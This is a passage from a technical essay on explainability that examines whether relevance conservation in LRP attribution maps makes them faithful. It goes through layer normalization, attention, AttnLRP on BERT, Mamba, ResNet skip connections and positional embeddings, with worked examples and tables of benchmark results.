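They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can make the grass relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of only about 3%.

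Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, which was the correct result.

These are good reasons not to treat the least similar map as the best one, but they are a weaker defence of the positive-only rule. The comparison between classes involves no random weights, and noise can't explain why two maps are nearly identical. Grass that is irrelevant to every class should stay dark in every map, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the two animals should not look equally relevant to both classes. The LRP maps in the reply's main VGG-16 example came from a composite that uses the basic rule in the top layers, which is less vulnerable to the problem than using the positive-only rule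 throughout.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether there is any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the insensitive maps show the input information the network uses for its decision, and that their values are not scores of the inputs. If so, the maps may still be useful, but it would be a mistake to read them as shares of f(x), a reading that conservation encourages.

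### Planting the answer in a benchmark

Newer benchmarks try to combine a known answer with more realistic models. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests class activation maps, another type of heatmap, on images of circles, squares and triangles placed over busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape alone determines the class, so the paper counts any attribution to the background as an error.

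The suppressor results cast doubt on that last step. A network might compare a shape's edge with the pixels just outside it, or use the background to correct for clutter. Those pixels would contain no information about the class but would still affect the score.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this mismatch between the planted answer and the trained model by pairing its data with handcrafted models. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes tabular benchmarks that define the correct answer independently of the model. As an alternative for images, it describes changing parts of the picture and deriving their importance from the model's response.

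Experimenters know exactly what a handcrafted model computes, but its weights may be unlike those that training produces. Changing the input works on any trained model, but the "known answer" is then a kind of leave-one-out score. On the subtraction task, leave-one-out scores put only a quarter of their weight on the two numbers that mattered.

The arithmetic task produced several clear failures, and one is enough to refute the claim that a conserving rule must give the right answer. These small tests don't show how often such rules fail on large models, because the LSTMs had 17 parameters, the noise model has two inputs, and the artificial images had 64 pixels. Success on a small model doesn't reliably carry over to a larger one either, since signal-take-all did worse on the same arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells. Randomization tests can be run on full-sized classifiers, but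 a map can pass them and still highlight the wrong pixels. Estimating a failure rate would require many large trained networks whose computations are already understood, and people need attribution methods least for such networks.

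## Networks in which conservation was broken and then repaired

The best evidence in favour of conservation comes from types of network that LRP was not designed for. In Transformers, residual networks and Mamba models, researchers found layers that did not conserve total relevance. They changed the propagation rules for those layers to restore conservation, and the new heatmaps usually did better in perturbation tests.

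This suggests that conservation makes explanations more faithful, but the improvement could also come from how a repair changes the relevance of individual inputs. Perturbation tests depend only on how the inputs are ranked, not on the sum of their relevance. Some of the experiments can help separate the two effects because they compare several rules that all conserve relevance.

### Layer normalization

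*XAI for Transformers* looks for breaks by applying gradient times input to one component at a time and comparing the total relevance on its two sides. A component conserves relevance under this rule if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number multiplies its outputs by the same number. A ReLU layer without biases does this, but layer normalization, which Transformers use throughout, does not. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation:

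yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(Var + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to LRP's stabilizer. Doubling all the inputs leaves the outputs almost unchanged, so the gradient registers almost no effect from scaling them together. The total relevance therefore collapses:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = [ε / (Var + ε)] · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

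The individual relevances are nonzero but cancel when summed. This is easier to calculate for RMSNorm, a simpler variant of LayerNorm that only divides by the root mean square. For inputs of 1 and 7, the divisor is 5, so the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. Suppose the score is their sum, 1.6.

| Attribution | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.168 | −0.168 | 0 |
| Divisor treated as a constant | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
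| Leave-one-out | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.372 |

The second row shows the repair, in which the software treats the divisor as a fixed number during the backward pass, making the layer linear. This restores the total by leaving out each input's effect on the divisor. The result looks far more sensible than the first row, since x₂ supplied most of the score, but the leave-one-out scores are equal because normalization scales up whichever input remains.

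### Attention

An attention head outputs a weighted average of tokens, which are the words or image patches that the network processes. It scores how well each token matches a query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A token therefore affects the output in two ways, through its own value and through the weights. Gradient times input counts both effects, and the total comes out as

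Σ R(tokens) + Σ R(queries) = Σ R(outputs) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens under the attention weights for output j. *XAI for Transformers* derives this for scores and tokens that average zero, but the formula holds without that assumption. The covariance is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from the tokens.

The repair treats the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then goes to the tokens in the average, and the query gets none.

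A minimal attention head has two tokens, with values 1 and −1, and a query of 1. Each matching score is the token's value times the query. Applying softmax to the scores gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.76.

| Attribution | Token 1 | Token −1 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| Weights treated as constants | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |
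| Leave-one-out | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.82 |

The repair corrects the total but moves all three values further from the leave-one-out scores. It also changes the second token's value from small and positive to negative. The positive value was right, because setting that token to zero lowers the output from 0.76 to 0.73. The output falls because the token's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.27, which leaves less weight for the first token.

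### Sums and scores after the Transformer repairs

*XAI for Transformers* plots the relevance sum against the output score for two trained models. One classifies sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), and the other classifies handwritten digits that are cut into patches and linked as a graph. Without the repairs, the sums were far from the scores. On the digits they were almost anticorrelated, so a higher score tended to come with a lower sum. With both repairs, the sums were close to the scores, and the paper attributes the remaining gaps to biases in linear layers.

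The paper then tested the rankings by adding tokens to an empty input, most relevant first. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Random order | No repair | Attention repaired | Normalization repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
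| Emotions in tweets | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Molecules (BACE) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Digits | 0.324 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Using both repairs raised the score on all nine datasets, by 0.055 on average. Most of that gain came from the normalization repair, which raised the score by 0.049 on its own. The attention repair alone raised it by only 0.009 on average and slightly lowered it on IMDB and BACE.

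The digits show most clearly that a map can fail conservation badly and still rank the inputs well. Their sums were far off before the repair, but the ranking was already almost as good as it was afterwards. A second test, which removes the least relevant patches first and measures the squared change in output, gave a similar result. The error was 69.8 for a random order, 18.1 without repairs and 17.5 with both.

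The corrected sum alone can't explain the gains on the other datasets. Adding the same amount to each token would give every unrepaired map the right total, but the order of the tokens would stay the same, and so would the score in the table. The improvement must come from how the repair redistributes relevance among the tokens. Conservation was useful because it led the researchers to the layer where gradient times input was going wrong.

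### A softmax rule that loses relevance

Achtibat and colleagues object that treating the attention weights as constants leaves out part of the computation. Their method, AttnLRP, keeps the normalization repair but handles attention differently. It sends half of a head's relevance to the values being averaged and half to the attention weights. The second half then has to pass backward through the softmax to the matching scores, using the rule

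Rᵢ = zᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where zᵢ is a matching score, sᵢ the softmax output and R′ᵢ the relevance that arrives there. This is gradient times input applied to the softmax.

The rule generally does not conserve relevance. If all the scores equal some number c, the total it passes on is

Σᵢ Rᵢ = c (Σᵢ R′ᵢ − Σᵢ sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ) = 0

because the softmax outputs sum to one. So a head that attends equally to every token with equal scores loses everything that went to its weights, which is half of its relevance. The table shows what happens when relevances of 3 and 1 arrive at a softmax with two inputs.

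| Matching scores | Softmax outputs | Relevance passed on | Total (4 arrived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2 and −2 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | −1.57 and 0.52 | −1.05 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | −0.52 and −0.52 | −1.05 |

The last two rows differ only by a constant added to both scores. The constant doesn't change the softmax output or anything the network computes afterwards, but it flips the sign of the second token's relevance.

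Achtibat and colleagues argue that a softmax has something like a built-in bias, since it outputs 1/N for each of N inputs even when all of them are zero, and that this bias should absorb part of the relevance. They acknowledge that this technically violates conservation, but they prefer to call the relevance preserved because one can treat the bias as an extra neuron that receives it. They also report that most rules that force the softmax to conserve relevance can become numerically unstable.

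The argument for a bias is reasonable, but if its share counts as conserved, conservation rules out almost nothing, because any rule conserves relevance when an extra neuron can receive whatever is left over. In the first row of the table, that neuron would receive all 4 units.

Later work sometimes omits this qualification. You et al. write that AttnLRP's attention rules conserve relevance locally. The rule that splits a product's relevance equally between its factors does so, up to the stabilizer, but the softmax rule does so only if the hidden bias counts as an input. Their formula for the softmax rule does not list this bias.

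### Two LRP variants on BERT

Comparing AttnLRP with the older repair is useful because AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax, which the older repair avoids. You et al. applied both methods to BERT, a 12-layer language model, after fine-tuning it on two sets of film reviews. They call the older repair CP-LRP. They removed one token at a time to get leave-one-out scores, then measured how well each method's relevance scores correlated with these. They also ran a perturbation test, which removes tokens from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and takes the difference between the two results. Higher is better in every column.

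| Method | SST: correlation | SST: perturbation | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, the variant that conserves relevance in the attention step agrees much better with leave-one-out. The results for integrated gradients weaken this support for conservation, because the method is complete by design but has a correlation of about zero on both datasets. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, is not designed to produce scores that sum to the output, yet it did better than integrated gradients on all four measures.

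The two faithfulness measures also rank the LRP variants differently. On SST, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP in the perturbation test, although its correlation with leave-one-out was less than half as high. On IMDB, the two had almost the same correlation, but CP-LRP did somewhat better in the perturbation test. Even leave-one-out did not score best in either perturbation test. This is less surprising on IMDB, where the test removed blocks of 16 tokens but the leave-one-out scores came from removing single tokens.

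You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation largely to the softmax. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the slope at the current scores, and when the softmax is nearly flat, that slope is a poor indicator of the effect of removing a token. CP-LRP avoids this problem by assigning no relevance to the attention weights, queries or keys.

They then switched off the softmax rule in only some layers. On SST, switching it off in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve layers. Switching it off in layers 3 to 12 gave a perturbation score of 0.95, against 0.79 for all twelve. In both cases, a network that still lost relevance in its early layers did at least as well as one with the rule switched off in every layer.

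They conclude that the rule does most harm in the middle and later layers, but this fits the SST results better than the IMDB results. On IMDB, switching the rule off only in the last two layers reduced the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching it off in the first seven raised it to 0.30. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the results don't show a steady improvement as the leaks disappear.

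None of these comparisons depends on the total relevance, because the perturbation test uses only the ranking of the tokens by relevance and the correlations use rescaled maps. They compare different ways of distributing relevance, one of which happens to conserve more of it.

### Mamba models

Mamba models process text in order and keep a running summary of what came before, called the state. Their computing cost grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a Transformer's grows with the square of the length. At each step t, a Mamba layer updates its state h and produces an output y:

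hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

A Mamba layer computes the matrices A, B and C from its input, so the input determines what the layer keeps and discards. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) applied gradient times input to each part of the architecture and found three places where conservation fails.

The first is an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, y = x · σ(x). Its gradient has an extra term because the sigmoid also changes with x. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. Treating the sigmoid as a constant when computing the gradient removes the surplus.

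The second is the state update. The input affects the state directly and also through A, B and C, so gradient times input counts it more than once. The repair treats the three matrices as constants, much as CP-LRP treats attention weights.

The third is a gate, which multiplies the layer's output by a second signal computed from the same input. Gradient times input assigns the full relevance of the product to each factor, so the total doubles. The repair halves both shares, giving the same equal split that AttnLRP uses for products.

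Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted relevance sums against output scores for a language model with 130 million parameters and for an image classifier. With gradient times input, the sums were far from the scores on both models. With the three repairs, most points moved close to the line where the two are equal. The researchers attribute the remaining gaps to biases in the linear and convolutional layers, which leak relevance as described earlier.

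The perturbation scores improved greatly. The test removes inputs from most to least relevant and in reverse, then measures the area between the two curves, so a random ranking scores about zero. On ImageNet, gradient times input scored −0.018 and the repaired method scored 4.715. An intermediate version that repairs only the normalization layers scored 2.548. MambaAttr, an attention-based method that isn't built to sum to the output, scored 2.676, more than twice integrated gradients' score of 1.217. On a set of short medical biographies, gradient times input did worse than random with the largest model, scoring −1.434, while the repaired method scored 7.083.

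These gains still combine better totals with a different distribution. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also changed one rule at a time while keeping the others fixed:

| Version | Conserves at the changed part? | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| SiLU not repaired | no | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Gate not repaired | no | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate treated as a constant | yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |
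| State update not repaired | no | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The gate provides the clearest evidence for conservation in any of these papers. Its two factors receive equal relevance both before and after the repair, so the repair only removes the doubling. Even so, the score rises by 15% on SST-2 and 17% on ImageNet.

Correcting the scale can change the ranking here because relevance reaches the inputs along paths that cross different numbers of gates. Mamba models have shortcuts around their blocks, so some paths skip gates that others cross. Each unrepaired gate doubles the relevance passing through it, so a path through five of them has its relevance multiplied by 32, while a path that bypasses them all keeps its original scale. If every path crossed the same number of gates, the doubling would multiply the whole map by one number and the ranking would stay the same.

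The function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ · x₂, which has one shortcut, shows the effect. At the point (5, 2), its output is 9. Gradient times input gives 5 to x₁ and 8 to x₂, which ranks x₂ first. Halving the shares at the product gives 5 and 4, which sum to 9 and match the leave-one-out scores. Local conservation can make the ranking more accurate because it keeps the branches of a network on a common scale. Correcting only the total would not have the same benefit, since multiplying 5 and 8 by 9/13 still leaves x₂ first.

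In the same table, another rule that conserves relevance at the gate scored 1.577 and 3.592, lower than the unrepaired rule, which doubles relevance at every gate. Instead of halving both shares, this conserving rule treats the gating signal as a constant and sends all the relevance through the other factor. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explain that halving stays closer to the direction of the gradient. The unrepaired rule therefore scored higher because it divided the relevance better, even though it didn't conserve it.

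The choice of rule in ordinary layers also affected the score. In the image classifier, using the gamma rule in every projection and convolutional layer scored 4.196, using the basic rule in all of them scored 4.684, and using the gamma rule in the convolutional layers alone scored 4.715. Without biases, all three would pass on the same total relevance.

### Skip connections

Branches also need a common scale in ResNet-50, which consists mainly of 16 modules. Each module adds the output of a block of three convolutional layers to that of a skip connection around the block. Otsuki and colleagues point out that the usual formulas pass relevance between consecutive layers and don't specify how to divide it where a skip connection rejoins the network. If both branches received the full relevance, the total would double at every module and end up 65,536 times too large.

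They tested two ways of dividing it. One gives half to each branch. The other divides it according to the absolute size of what each branch contributed:

R_skip = R · |h_skip| / (|h_skip| + |h_block|)

where h_skip and h_block are the values that the two branches add. Both rules conserve relevance whatever the values are. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they plotted the relevance sum at the input and at two points inside the network against the predicted probability, which was the score being explained. The points lay exactly on the line at all three places. They show these sums only for the repaired method, so the plots don't reveal how large the error was before.

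To test faithfulness, they inserted pixels in order of relevance, then deleted them in the same order, and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. On ImageNet, their version of LRP scored 0.545 and an older version scored 0.011. Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions using a late layer of the network, scored 0.371.

The increase from 0.011 to 0.545 is weaker evidence for conservation than it seems, because the comparison includes more than the new rule for skip connections. Otsuki and colleagues found that their maps concentrated too much relevance on irrelevant areas, so they added a final step that rounds the values to a few levels. The rounded values need not sum to the output. As printed, their formula places the levels 8 units apart, although the output is a probability of at most 1.

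In a separate comparison, rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Rounding can't reverse the order of two pixels, but it can create ties. Since the test uses only the order, the gain of 0.134 must come from how the software ordered tied pixels. It may, for instance, have inserted and deleted neighbouring pixels together. The score without rounding is still far above 0.011, so the conserving rules probably account for much of the improvement. But the paper did not check the sum of the map that produced the published score.

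The comparison of rules for skip connections gives a better idea of what conservation contributes. Otsuki and colleagues tried both ways of dividing relevance, and they also tried sending none of it through skip connections that merely copy their input. All four combinations conserve the total:

| Division of relevance | Copying skips receive relevance? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | no | 0.510 |
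| Equal halves | yes | 0.517 |
| By absolute size | no | 0.510 |
| By absolute size | yes | 0.545 |

The perturbation test, not conservation, identified the best of the four rules. That rule splits relevance according to absolute size, as Bach and colleagues did in their counterexample of a conserving but meaningless decomposition. It gives a block credit even for a value that the block reduced. This flaw may matter less here, because Otsuki and colleagues use the positive-only rule elsewhere in the network and so already discard opposing evidence.

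### Positional embeddings

Transformers also need to know where each token stands, since attention by itself ignores order. Many models add a vector for the position, P, to the vector for the token, E, before the first layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier methods break conservation because they assign nothing to P. They divide the relevance of the sum between its two terms:

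R(P) = P · R(E + P) / (E + P + ε)

Whether conservation was broken depends on what counts as the input. *XAI for Transformers* checks the relevance sum at the first layer, after positional embeddings have been added to the token embeddings, so the total includes the positional share. That share is missing only if one separates the two embeddings and reports the token's part alone.

Newer language models such as LLaMA use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys in every attention layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotations as additional inputs and give them half of the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys. Their proof that this conserves relevance assumes that the standard rules already conserve it, in which case there is no missing relevance to recover. If the relevance assigned to the tokens stays the same,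 adding positional relevance makes the total too large unless the positional relevance sums to zero.

The final map doesn't conserve relevance either. To get one number per token, Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive contributions across all vector components and layers. If a token has contributions of 5 and −4, it counts as 5 instead of 1. The conservation proofs therefore apply to the contributions before this step, not to the final map that the experiments test.

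They compared their combined map with AttnLRP and with a map made only from the positional part. The table gives results for the test that adds tokens in order of relevance, where a higher area under the curve and a lower error are better.

| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | Area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
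| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | Area | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | Error | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | Area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | Area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | Error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The combined map beats AttnLRP in every row, though often by little. Bakish and colleagues state that it reduces the error on Tiny-LLaMA by 51.41%, but that is the figure for the position-only map, and the combined map reduces the error by 39%. When they removed tokens instead of adding them, the combined map's error on Tiny-LLaMA was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.08 against 4.03.

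The position-only map comes close to AttnLRP on most measures and beats it on several. This is the more surprising result, because the map leaves out everything assigned to the token vectors and so should be a seriously incomplete account of the whole output. Bakish and colleagues take the map's performance as a sign that positional relevance carries an important part of the signal. In rotary models, however, the name "position-only" is somewhat misleading, because the map consists of relevance that reached each token's query and key, which depend on the token's meaning as well as its position. The map may do well partly because it measures how much attention relied on each token.

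They also tested DeiT, an image classifier that comes in three sizes. For these models they report the share of total relevance that belongs to positions. This is the closest they come to measuring the sum before and after the repair. Each of the other columns shows the result for AttnLRP first and the combined map second.

| Model | Positional share | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object |
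|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16.75% | 43.8, 50.1 | 2.8, 3.6 | 52.9, 55.9 |
| Small | 22.39% | 50.7, 53.5 | 10.5, 9.1 | 50.0, 51.7 |
| Base | 9.22% | 52.2, 55.0 | 10.8, 9.9 | 50.1, 51.4 |

Most results improve, but the tiny model does worse when the most relevant patches are removed first. The amount of missing relevance doesn't predict the size of the gain. In the first test, the small and base models both gained 2.8 points, although the positional share was more than twice as large in the small one. Three models are too few to rule out a relationship, but if the missing relevance itself were the problem, one would expect the model missing the most relevance to benefit most.

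In another experiment on LLaMA-2 7B, Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects only positive contributions from each layer, which they had added to keep negative contributions in the final layers from cancelling positional relevance. The area fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. So adding positional relevance did not help on its own, and the improvement depended on a step that stops the map from summing to the output.
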